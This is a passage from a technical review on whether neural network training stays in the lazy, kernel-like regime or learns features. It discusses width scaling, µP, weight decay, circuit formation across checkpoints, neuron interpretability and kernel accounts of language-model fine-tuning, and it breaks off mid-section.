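Training with Adam and cross-entropy does not guarantee feature learning. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) used both to train fully connected ReLU networks with three or four layers on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10 photographs. They used LeCun initialization, which matches the standard parameterization. Feature learning had already faded at widths less than a tenth of those of language models.

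Their main measure compares the overall size of the empirical NTK before and after training:

β = (Tr K_best − Tr K₀) / Tr K₀.

K₀ is the kernel at initialization, K_best is the kernel at the lowest test loss, and Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. β would be zero in a perfectly lazy network. In these experiments it eventually fell as n^(−0.8) for the three-layer networks and n^(−0.7) for the four-layer ones, so making a network ten times wider cut the kernel's relative growth by a factor of five or six.

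The second measure was the kernel's effective rank, roughly the number of independent patterns the network can learn at an appreciable rate. It rose with width and then levelled off, in most cases at about the width where β began to fall. Nikolaou and colleagues take this width as the greatest that supports feature learning, and put it at about 500 for the digits and clothing and 1,000 for the photographs. For comparison, they cite widths of 14,336 for the feed-forward layers of the language model Mistral-7B and 18,432 to 73,728 for those of Google's Gemma models.

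Nikolaou and colleagues caution that their widths "do not directly generalize" to transformers. One reason is that each network trained on just 100 images. Lee and colleagues had found that a network departs further from its linearization as the dataset grows, and Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that large training sets may move the transition to greater widths. Depth also mattered, since the two measures changed at clearly different widths in the three-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 but changed together in the four-layer networks.

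The choice of learning rate may have mattered even more. Nikolaou and colleagues set it low enough for the test loss to reach its minimum after 400 to 1,000 epochs. At a given learning rate, a wide network fits its data sooner than a narrow one because more neurons move its output toward the target. Keeping the training time roughly fixed therefore means lowering the learning rate quickly as the network widens. By the same kind of estimate as before, each neuron then moves by only about 1/√n, which is lazy training. Haas and colleagues instead looked for the learning rate that gave the best result, as developers do.

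The comparison also uses language models' widest layers, the feed-forward layers, which are usually several times as wide as the residual stream. Using the residual stream instead would make the gap smaller. These points do not make the finding wrong. A network with standard initialization, Adam and cross-entropy can become lazy at ordinary widths if it has little data and a small learning rate, which might happen when a developer trains a large model on a small scientific dataset.

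### Agreement between networks of different widths

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) compared networks of many widths on image and language tasks, mostly using each training example only once, as language-model developers generally do. They found that µP networks approach a common trained state as they get wider. If width were making them lazier, the wider networks would end training with internal representations closer and closer to their random starting state.

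The width needed for a network's loss curve to match those of wider networks depended on the task. A width of 128 was enough for CIFAR-5m, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10 with five million images, while ImageNet needed about 512. Transformers making one pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, needed around 4,000, which is within the range developers use. As width grew, the networks also agreed more closely on individual predictions, feature kernels and attention patterns.

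On the harder tasks, ImageNet and language modelling, the agreement lasted only for a certain number of steps. Narrower networks then began to fall behind, and wider ones did so later. Averaging the predictions of several narrow networks did not make up the difference. The infinite-width limit may therefore describe the early part of a language model's pretraining well and the end less well, and the end produces the model that interpretability researchers study. Vyas and colleagues nonetheless found that attention patterns and feature kernels kept the same general form.

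These results do not contradict those of Nikolaou and colleagues, because µP is designed to keep features moving at any width. Vyas and colleagues stress that they did not see the same consistency under NTK scaling, and the standard parameterization also lacked it in a test with fully connected networks. Vyas and colleagues also widened their transformers by enlarging a fixed number of attention heads, whereas Haas and colleagues added more 32-dimensional heads, which may lead to a different limit.

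Some newer evidence comes from models without such special scaling. In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT models of different widths on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. After the early part of training, the losses of models of width 384 and 768 differed by roughly a constant across passages, so a passage that was harder than another for one model was also harder for the other, by nearly the same amount. A model of width 64 did not fit this pattern. This extends the consistency across widths to another measure, but it concerns only the models' outputs, which can agree without the models having similar representations.

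### How far pretraining moves a language model

Zhang and colleagues also used cosine similarity to measure how far the weights and hidden states of their 124-million-parameter model, which has a width of 768, moved during training. After 5,000 steps, both were far from their initial values with all six optimizers they tried.

The six runs used different optimizers but began from the same random weights and used the same data in the same order. If training had been lazy, all six models would have stayed near those weights, and so near one another. Instead, the hidden states of the other five models grew less and less similar to those of the model trained with Adam, even though their losses on different passages followed almost the same pattern. This is direct evidence that pretraining a small language model is not lazy, but it does not show that the changes are relevant to the task or intelligible.

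Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured how far one training step moved a layer's output in LLaMA-style models, as a fraction of that output's size. µP is designed to keep this fraction the same at every width n. Its learning-rate rule assumes that weight updates line up with a layer's inputs better than the existing weights do, by a factor of about √n. In these models, that assumption held only briefly at the start of training, and then the factor fell to about 1.

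Kosson and colleagues trace the failure to large batches. Each update combines corrections for many tokens, so the layer's output on any one token changes partly because of the corrections for the others. When the tokens in a batch greatly outnumber the dimensions of the layer's input, these side effects outweigh the effect of the token's own correction. Their batches contained about a million tokens, and the widest layer input had about 6,000 dimensions.

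This seems to conflict with Haas and colleagues' finding that alignment hardly depends on width. However, they mainly tracked the total change in the weights since initialization, using a measure that depends on the direction a matrix stretches most. Kosson and colleagues tracked single updates, averaged over all directions, and used batches about eight times as large. Both groups still found settings in which the hidden layers of wide language models kept changing as much as those of narrow ones.

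Weight decay helped cause this in the LLaMA models. At each step it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. µP lowers η in wider models, which also weakens the decay unless the developer raises λ to compensate. When Kosson and colleagues raised λ, features changed at a similar rate in narrow and wide models for the rest of training. When they did not, features in the wide model changed much more slowly later in training.

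### What weight decay does to the initial weights

Weight decay also gradually removes the random weights that a model started with. Kosson and colleagues write a layer's weights after t steps as

W(t) = (1 − ηλ)^t W(0) + a decayed sum of all the updates.

Suppose the learning rate η is 0.0003, the weight decay λ is 0.1 and training lasts 500,000 steps. Each step multiplies the initial weight's direct contribution by 0.99997, so by the end it has shrunk to about e^(−15), or three ten-millionths, of its original size. At width 4,096, a typical hidden weight starts at about 0.016, which leaves a contribution of about 0.000000005. Kosson and colleagues estimate that the size of AdamW-trained weights settles at around √(η/λ), or 0.055 in this example. Practically all of that comes from the updates.

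The calculation assumes a constant learning rate. If the average over the run is half the peak value of 0.0003, weight decay multiplies the initial weights by e^(−7.5), or about 1/1,800. Shorter runs can preserve more. With 20 billion tokens in batches of a million, a learning rate that rises to a peak of 0.004 and then falls linearly, and a weight decay of 0.1, the initial weights would shrink to about 2% of their original size. Some developers also exempt certain weights from decay. Haas and colleagues mention that the makers of OLMo, an open language model, do not apply it to the model's embeddings.

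The usual proofs of lazy training require a model's weights to end up near their random initial values. The weights of a model trained like the one in the example do not, which is a strong reason to doubt that a linear approximation around the initial weights could describe all of pretraining.

However, the example does not show that the model's features are new or useful. Weight decay would also erase the initial output weights of a model with fixed random features and a trained output layer, while its features stayed the same. When all the layers train, the initial weights can still have a lasting indirect influence, because each update depends on the current weights. The initial weights may determine which neuron comes to detect a particular word, even after their original values have disappeared.

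Features could stay the same even as the weights turn over. In the example, the direct contribution of any single update halves about every 23,000 steps, but later updates could rebuild a feature as the earlier contributions fade. Fort and colleagues' image classifiers, in which the kernel changed quickly at first and then only slowly, suggest that something like this is possible.

The tangent kernel can also keep some of its useful properties when the weights move a long way. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) proves this for fully connected networks trained with squared loss, weight decay and added noise. If such a network is wide enough, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is likely to stay safely above zero, whether or not the weights stay near their initial values. This lets the network continue to fit its data.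 The kernel can still change, and in the paper's experiments the network's gradients moved away from their initial values.

Small changes in the weights are equally hard to interpret, because many of them together can change a neuron's activation substantially if they align with its inputs. The size of the weight change is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how the activations change.

### Which released models use µP

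Developers adopt µP mainly to avoid the high cost of tuning learning rates on large models. Kosson and colleagues call µP a "cornerstone of efficient training at scale", but Haas and colleagues describe the standard parameterization as the dominant practice.

Kosson and colleagues list several language models with published training recipes that used µP or a variant, including Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. The evidence for other models is weaker:

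| Model | Evidence cited by Kosson and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Used an internal technique called MetaP |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | Configuration files suggest µP |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Technical report cites a µP paper with OpenAI co-authors |

A citation does not establish that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with µP, and the name MetaP is not enough to tell how closely Meta's technique follows it. Kosson and colleagues infer that some commercial models with undisclosed training details probably use similar scaling.

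Even an explicit statement that a model used µP is ambiguous. Katie Everett and colleagues found in 2024 that, for transformers, the standard initialization with µP's layer-by-layer learning rates worked as well as full µP or better. Kosson and colleagues use this simpler version and still call it µP. They also argue that, with suitably adjusted weight decay, µP's learning-rate scaling helps in practice because it limits the early updates. In their LLaMA experiments, a slower, roughly exponential increase in the learning rate at the start of training could often replace that scaling.

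A model trained with µP has not necessarily learned features. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points out that the regime of a very wide network depends on initialization scale, learning rate and width together. A developer could still make a µP network nearly lazy by using a large output multiplier or a very small learning rate. The LLaMA models whose features changed more slowly at larger widths also used µP.

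A model trained without µP is not necessarily lazy either. The GPT models of Haas and colleagues used the standard parameterization, and their hidden layers kept learning at every width tested. To find out what happened in a particular model, researchers have to compare its activations before and after training. Outsiders can do this only if the developer publishes the initial weights, as Pythia's developers did, or enough detail to reproduce them.

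## Evidence of learned structure in trained language models

Saved checkpoints let researchers directly compare a language model's activations before and after training. Pythia's developers published 154 checkpoints for each model size, from random initialization to 300 billion tokens of training (*When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, 2026). If a model trained lazily, its hidden activations on a given text would be nearly the same in the first and last checkpoints. A component that is missing at the start and present later is therefore evidence that the model did not train lazily.

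Evidence of learned structure has to come from inside the model, such as a new attention pattern, which is incompatible with lazy training. An ability that appears halfway through training is not enough, because a lazy model's behaviour can also change in stages as it learns the patterns of its fixed kernel one after another.

### The sudden appearance of induction heads

The best-known case is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared earlier in a text, for example, the circuit predicts "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic tracked its formation in transformers of up to 13 billion parameters. The circuit's attention heads appeared within a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The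 researchers measured this by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th.

One-layer transformers, which cannot form the two-step circuit, did not show this change. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that one layer was enough to form the circuit, one-layer models showed it too. They also removed the heads from small models, and much of the ability disappeared. For the largest models, their evidence was mainly that the two developments happened at the same time.

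If an untrained attention head spreads its attention evenly over 500 earlier tokens, the token after the earlier "Mrs" receives 0.2%. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the head's scores, so as a rough estimate, training must raise that token's score by ln 499, or about 6.2, relative to the others for it to receive half of the attention. In the lazy limit, the change in the scores would instead shrink toward zero as the model widened.

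Zhong and Andreas found a similar pattern in transformers with frozen attention layers, so the new pattern does not prove that the head's own weights changed. But the hidden activations changed in those transformers too, so training that produces an induction head is not lazy in either case.

### Features and circuits across checkpoints

Newer studies follow many features at once. An ordinary SAE is tied to the activations it was trained on, so its features at one checkpoint have no fixed counterparts at another. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) solves this with a *crosscoder*, which describes the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. Each feature has a separate direction in each checkpoint, and the length of the direction shows how strongly the feature is present there. For two checkpoints, one can compare the lengths d₁ and d₂ by

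R = d₂ / (d₁ + d₂).

A feature with length 0.1 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.9 at the later one has R = 0.9 and belongs mostly to the later checkpoint. In a lazily trained model, the activations would barely differ between checkpoints, so R should be near 0.5 for every feature.

The paper applies this to Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Features that detect particular tokens give way to more abstract grammatical ones. The paper also estimates how much the model's output depends on each feature by approximating the effect of setting the feature to zero. This distinguishes when a feature appears from when the model starts to rely on it. The earliest checkpoint is already partly trained, so the comparison mainly tests whether pretraining continues to build features. The change in Pythia's features after the first few billion tokens suggests a longer period of feature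 learning than in Fort and colleagues' image classifiers, which learned most of their kernel early and then behaved almost lazily.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes a similar comparison for the unembedding matrix of Pythia-160M. A dictionary of directions fitted to the final matrix reconstructs it well but fails on early checkpoints. A dictionary that spans the checkpoints can describe both the early and final matrices with one set of features, though it needs a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint. The comparison is weaker evidence about hidden features, because even a model with frozen hidden layers would have to train its output weights.

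*PolyPythias* (2025), a set of fifty pretraining runs that vary the random seed and the model size, tests whether the course of training depends on the starting weights. It reports that the models encoded linguistic information mainly between steps 1,000 and 10,000, or about 2 to 20 billion tokens, and made most of their improvements between steps 10,000 and 100,000. All but a few unstable runs followed this course. The growth of linguistic information in the hidden states is evidence against lazy training, because anything a probe can read from the hidden layers of a very wide lazy network could already be read at initialization. Agreement in performance across seeds would not be evidence against it, since an infinitely wide lazy network has the same kernel for every random draw.

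Circuits can also form in a particular order. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tests checkpoints of two OLMo-2 language models on prompts containing either two labels that each appear twice or four labels that each appear once. The 1-billion-parameter model could copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint tested, after 21 billion tokens. This ability already depended on an identifiable set of 16 attention heads that detect repeated tokens. Removing these heads lowered the model's margin in favour of the repeated label from +0.11 to −1.96.

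Later in training, the model learned not to give a label when no label was repeated. It still gave one on 60% of such prompts after 315 billion tokens, but on only 13% after 839 billion. It never learned the final step, picking the label that goes with the right class. The 7-billion-parameter model did this with 67% accuracy by 630 billion tokens. The same test on Pythia-1.4B was uninformative because that model stayed at chance throughout.

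The samples are small, with 30 prompts of each kind, and the later steps are changes in behaviour that a lazy model could in principle show too. Removing the 16 heads is stronger evidence because it ties one behaviour to specific parts of the model.

### Changing an intermediate step

Checkpoint studies show that structure appeared. To find out whether a model uses it, researchers intervene on the structure and watch the output. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, with a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They first built a replacement for the model's MLP layers out of sparse features and traced which features influenced which:

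1. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital city.
3. The two groups together raised the score of "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only stored a link from Dallas to Austin, there would have been no intermediate state to replace. The researchers said their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts left out some of the computation.

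In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used gradients to trace influence between a model's own MLP neurons, without training a replacement model. Small groups of neurons represented particular steps, such as going from a city to its state, and steering those groups changed the answer. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are" to fit the subject).

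Such a large effect from so few neurons is itself hard to reconcile with lazy training. In the earlier example of a lazy network with one hidden layer and 10,000 neurons, each neuron contributes about a ten-thousandth of what the network learns. If the output weights are normally distributed, even the 100 most influential neurons account for only about a tenth of the learned change. Feature learning allows a computation to concentrate in a few neurons but doesn't require it, since a very wide mean-field network spreads each learned feature over a whole cluster of neurons.

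*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for such groups without deciding in advance what they should do. It calls a group necessary if removing it substantially changes the model's next-token probabilities, and sufficient if removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers barely changes them. In one case, researchers kept six neurons, plus four that are always active, and removed all other MLP neurons in six layers. The median divergence from the original probabilities was 0.053. By a standard inequality, a divergence of that size means that the probability of any set of next tokens changed by at most about 16 percentage points. The attention heads and the other layers remained, so the ten neurons did not make the prediction alone. Many other prompts remained unexplained, either because the search missed the right group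 or because no small group exists.

Korznikov and two co-authors, whose tests of partly random SAEs raised doubts about dictionary features, built a model in which the true units are easier to identify. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on TinyStories with 8,192 MLP neurons per layer, of which only eight can be active on any token. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns a probability of 0.98 to "eat". They looked for the smallest group of neurons that preserves this prediction and scored it in two ways:

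faithfulness = P(eat) with only the circuit's neurons / P(eat) in the full model,

completeness = P(eat) without the circuit's neurons / P(eat) in the full model.

A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 on its own, and the model without it would score 0. For an 11-neuron circuit, these scores were 0.95 and 0.2, so the probability of "eat" was about 0.93 with the circuit alone and still about 0.20 without it. Some early neurons respond to words such as "for" and "something", others represent a hungry character, and later ones promote verbs. When Korznikov and colleagues forced the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95.

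### Can people understand single neurons?

The sparse model was designed to be readable. One test measured how well a language model could describe individual neurons, with guessing scoring 0.5. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.87, while neurons in ordinary dense models trained on the same data scored between 0.57 and 0.67. This agrees with the view, held by most interpretability researchers until recently, that polysemantic neurons are the wrong unit of analysis and that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or similar tools have to untangle them first.

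Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Each neuron has two "poles", its positive and negative activations. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. The figures are preliminary, and Cammarata cautions that they depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. The change from earlier estimates is still large. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

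Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. The new version used later improvements to the architecture but kept the same size and training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This suggests that whether features form and whether people can interpret them depend on different things.

The essay also describes neurons that come to respond to a wider range of text during training. One began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata argues that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons expanding to related features in this way. This history is more useful than the 90% estimate for judging whether training is lazy, because it shows a single neuron's responses changing during training.

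Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested similar claims in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. A second model could use the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Its simulations of the neurons' strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing those activations.

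Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, examined what MLP neurons add to the residual stream in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Each neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the name "John" when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate this neuron seem unrelated, but its contribution is the same in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually took many neurons, although most of them represented something related to it.

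The 1% and 90% figures measure different things, since a neuron could add one concept at a time and still have several functions. The 1% figure also relies on the J-lens, a method that reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers by averaging how later outputs respond to small changes there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions in a text contribute very noisy gradients, which can corrupt the average. As behavioural support, Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons could steer a model about as well as directions produced by trained methods.

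The headline figures in all these works come from trained models only. Tigges and colleagues include baselines with random directions, but these test whether neurons are special among the directions of a trained model, not what training contributed. Running the same tests on a randomly initialized model would probably affect some results more than others. Heap and colleagues showed that features of random transformers can get high explanation scores, often because they respond to a single token, so part of the 95% accuracy might remain. The repair test would have nothing to measure, because an untrained model predicts no better than chance and removing its neurons does no real damage. There would also be no reason for an untrained neuron to promote a name in the two contexts where the name is correct.

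Critics have focused on scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token if the loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%.

| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
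| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

As models get larger, the share of neurons needed falls, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number needed rises. A complete account of one prediction by a large model could therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if a person could understand each of them. The post also reports that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how tokens had been sorted among the experts before reaching the neurons. It did not yet include a test of this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

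Researchers also still disagree about superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress extra features into the residual stream but not into the neurons, where interference would create too much noise. The dense comparison models in *Sparse Transformer* did worse on its neuron-description test, but they were tiny, and the test used a weaker describer that saw only the texts activating each neuron. When Korznikov and colleagues compressed the sparse MLP's behaviour into a smaller dense MLP, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original ones. Severe compression can evidently produce superposition, but the two sides dispute whether ordinary pretraining of a large model does.

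### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if a model has learned features, its behaviour may have more than one explanation. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions such as XOR and searched exhaustively through the possible explanations. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, that one circuit could support several interpretations, and that more than one algorithm could fit the same network. The exhaustive search was possible because the networks were small, and nobody can do the same for a language model.

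Redundancy can make it impossible to identify a single mechanism from intervention data. Suppose either of two attention heads is enough to produce the right answer. A circuit containing just one of the heads then passes a sufficiency test, whichever head it is. Removing either head alone doesn't change the answer, so both heads fail a necessity test. Even if both heads are products of feature learning, these results don't determine which one to call the mechanism.

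*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found related problems in OLMo-2-1B. It defines a task's circuit as the components that rank among the most important on at least 95% of the task's examples. On a multiple-choice task about colours, removing a circuit drawn from the top 30% of components reduced accuracy from 93–98% to 28–30%, while removing an equally large random set reduced it to 38–63%. With circuits drawn from the top 10%, removing the random set reduced accuracy as much as removing the circuit. A large drop in accuracy after an ablation is therefore weak evidence for a circuit unless researchers also report the effect of a random ablation.

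The circuits also changed with further training. One of the tasks is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". From 9 billion tokens until the end of the main training stage, the circuit for this task scored 50–70% on a measure of how much the model depends on it. After a final stage of training on data chosen partly for benchmark tasks, it scored 9–13%. So an explanation that was right for one checkpoint could be mostly wrong for a later one.

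*Position*, the paper by Stella Biderman and colleagues that calls for the study of training dynamics, cites 2024 work by Curt Tigges and others that compared circuits across checkpoints and model sizes. The high-level mechanisms stayed consistent even where the specific components carrying them out changed. An explanation may therefore be more stable if it describes the algorithm's steps than if it lists the neurons.

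A feature can also reflect structure in the data that the model represents but does not use. The words of a film review carry its sentiment through random layers, as the dead-salmon tests showed, and they could do the same through trained layers that ignore sentiment. An SAE can also add false units. When Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the sparse model's MLP output, with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, it reconstructed the output with an error of only 3.8%, but its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 to the model's actual neuron vectors. A *transcoder*, which has to reproduce the MLP's computation by predicting its output from its input, came closer at 0.71, though a considerable gap remained.

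### Grounding interpretability in training dynamics

Several groups proposed in 2026 that interpretability should explain how mechanisms form as well as how they work. Biderman and colleagues would judge progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a property of a model before training finishes, correcting training when it goes wrong, and designing training to reliably produce a chosen property. They cite memorisation as an early success, since intermediate checkpoints were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what a finished model would memorise.

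Simon and colleagues want a mathematical theory of training, which they call *learning mechanics*. They compare its role in deep learning to that of physics, and the role of mechanistic interpretability to that of biology. The theory would mostly predict aggregate quantities from first principles, so it might explain when a kind of feature forms, or how many form, without identifying the neuron that detects "do it yourself".

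*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* borrows from renormalisation, the set of methods physicists use to describe a system at different levels of detail. A larger SAE may split a feature for "scientist" into separate features for Einstein and Turing, and nothing in the SAE's training determines which version is right. The network being interpreted learns structure in its data only down to some level of detail, and the paper proposes that interpretability tools should stop at the same level. Nobody has yet shown how to find that level in a large language model.

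A more basic problem is what to count as a circuit. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, began with the idea that gradient descent selects circuits much as evolution selects organisms, but came to think it assumes what most needs explaining. The essay tentatively suggests looking for parts that training strengthens and weakens together. Such a definition could help with the redundant heads, because two heads that grew at different times would belong to different circuits even if the finished model could use either.

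These proposals need testable predictions. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* tests whether the timing of circuit formation carries over between models by following the same induction task in three models of about a billion parameters, with different architectures and training data. A theory that could predict this timing from the data and training settings would help explain why induction heads form when they do, which studying a finished model cannot show.

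## Fine-tuning as small movement around a pretrained model

Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model to make it follow instructions or do a particular job. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already contain learned features and sometimes lasts only a few dozen steps, so it could be lazy even if the model's features changed a great deal in pretraining. This matters for interpretability because fine-tuning may introduce some of the behaviors researchers most want to detect.

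### The same expansion from a different starting point

Let θ_P stand for the pretrained weights. The linear approximation is now

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_P) + ∇f(x; θ_P) · (θ − θ_P).

Only the starting point has changed, but the tangent kernel now compares the gradients of a trained model. Each weight matrix contributes (h · h′)(g · g′) to the kernel, where h and h′ are the activations entering the matrix on two inputs, and g and g′ are the gradients of the model's output with respect to the matrix's output. (In a transformer, the contribution is a sum of such terms over pairs of text positions.) With random weights, both factors depend on the architecture and chance, but with pretrained weights, two film reviews that share no words can count as similar because both are hostile. Fort and colleagues had already shown with image classifiers how much a learned kernel can improve a linear model.

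If the kernel stays fixed and the loss is squared error, the earlier formula for a lazy network's predictions still applies, with the pretrained model's output replacing the output at random initialization. Fine-tuning then corrects only the pretrained model's errors on the training examples, and the correction spreads to other inputs in proportion to their similarity to those examples. Under the linear formula, applying half of the weight change would produce half of the change in output.

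### Kernel predictions for fourteen language tasks

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this account on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in blanks in text. Their 14 tasks included judging sentiment, sorting news by topic and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They gave the model 16 or 64 examples per class and fine-tuned it in two ways. The standard way attaches a new output layer. The other adds a prompt to the text. For a review, for example, they add "It was ___." and compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank.

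A good prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, so the model starts close to the right answers. This should make fine-tuning more likely to be lazy, because Chizat and colleagues' condition for laziness is easier to meet when the output needs to change less. Malladi and colleagues prove that prompted fine-tuning is lazy at infinite width if the model's initial error signal on the task vanishes as the pretrained model gets wider. This is a demanding assumption, because it means an infinitely wide model would solve the task without fine-tuning.

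They made two comparisons with real fine-tuning. In one, they fitted a kernel predictor to the examples used for fine-tuning, to test whether the pretrained gradients contain enough information for the task. In the other, they put the weight change from a real fine-tuning run into the linear formula, to test whether that run was close to linear. The table gives accuracy with prompts, 64 examples per class and the Adam optimizer. The kernel here uses only the signs of the gradients, to allow for Adam's rescaling.

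| Task | Pretrained | Kernel | Linearized | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes (SST-2) | 79.0% | 89.1% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Customer reviews (CR) | 86.2% | 93.9% | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| Film reviews, five classes (SST-5) | 32.6% | 49.1% | 42.9% | 48.5% |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 51.2% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 74.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 49.8% | 64.1% | 56.9% | 76.9% |

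The linear formula recovers 93% of the improvement from fine-tuning on SST-2 but only 26% on SNLI. Malladi and colleagues report that the kernel could consistently solve 12 of the 14 tasks, and that fine-tuning showed kernel behaviour on eight of these. They chose the thresholds by hand and advise readers to look at the underlying numbers. The thresholds are generous, because a run counts as linear if the formula recovers half of the improvement, and a kernel whose entries had all doubled would still count as fixed.

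The prompt greatly affected how closely the kernel matched fine-tuning. With plain gradient descent and 64 examples per class, the kernel trailed fine-tuning on SST-2 by 0.5 points with a prompt and 7.9 points with a new output layer. On a task of sorting questions by type, where the prompt was little more than a blank and a colon, the kernel reached 77.8% and fine-tuning 93.2%. The kernel did better without that prompt, at 81.9%, which is consistent with the prompt having caused the poor result.

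The results are harder to explain for tasks about whether one sentence follows from another. The pretrained model was already well above chance on SNLI, yet the kernel did poorly. On a similar task, RTE, the model started near chance and the kernel did nearly as well as fine-tuning. The pretrained model's initial accuracy evidently doesn't fully explain how well the kernel does, and Malladi and colleagues call this a "deeper mystery".

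More data also widened some of the gaps. On MNLI, another task of this kind, the kernel trailed plain gradient descent by 6.2 points with 16 examples per class, 8.3 with 64 and 11.0 with 512. On SST-2 the gap was only one point at 512. Even the largest of these datasets is far smaller than the hundreds of thousands of examples that developers use to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, so the results are weak evidence about that kind of training.

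A kernel can also succeed on a task when the fine-tuning run was not lazy. This happened on a news-topic task trained with Adam, apparently because the best learning rate was too large for the linear approximation to hold. Developers can enforce lazy fine-tuning with a penalty that pulls the weights back toward their pretrained values. *Explaining and Predicting Fine-Tuning in Large Models via Linearization* uses this penalty and, before training starts, uses the kernel's eigenvalues to bound how well the model will fit its data.

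The kernel view may also explain why LoRA works. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to it. Malladi and colleagues show that LoRA's initial gradients are random projections of the full gradients. Random projections roughly preserve inner products, so with enough dimensions the kernel and the learned function should be nearly the same as in full fine-tuning. If so, the low rank of a LoRA update is weak evidence about how complicated the learned behaviour is.

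### How one example shifts other answers

The same kernel describes the side effects of a single training step. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse how training on one answer changes the probabilities of others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates their central equation for a training example (x, y) and another prompt x′:

Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y).

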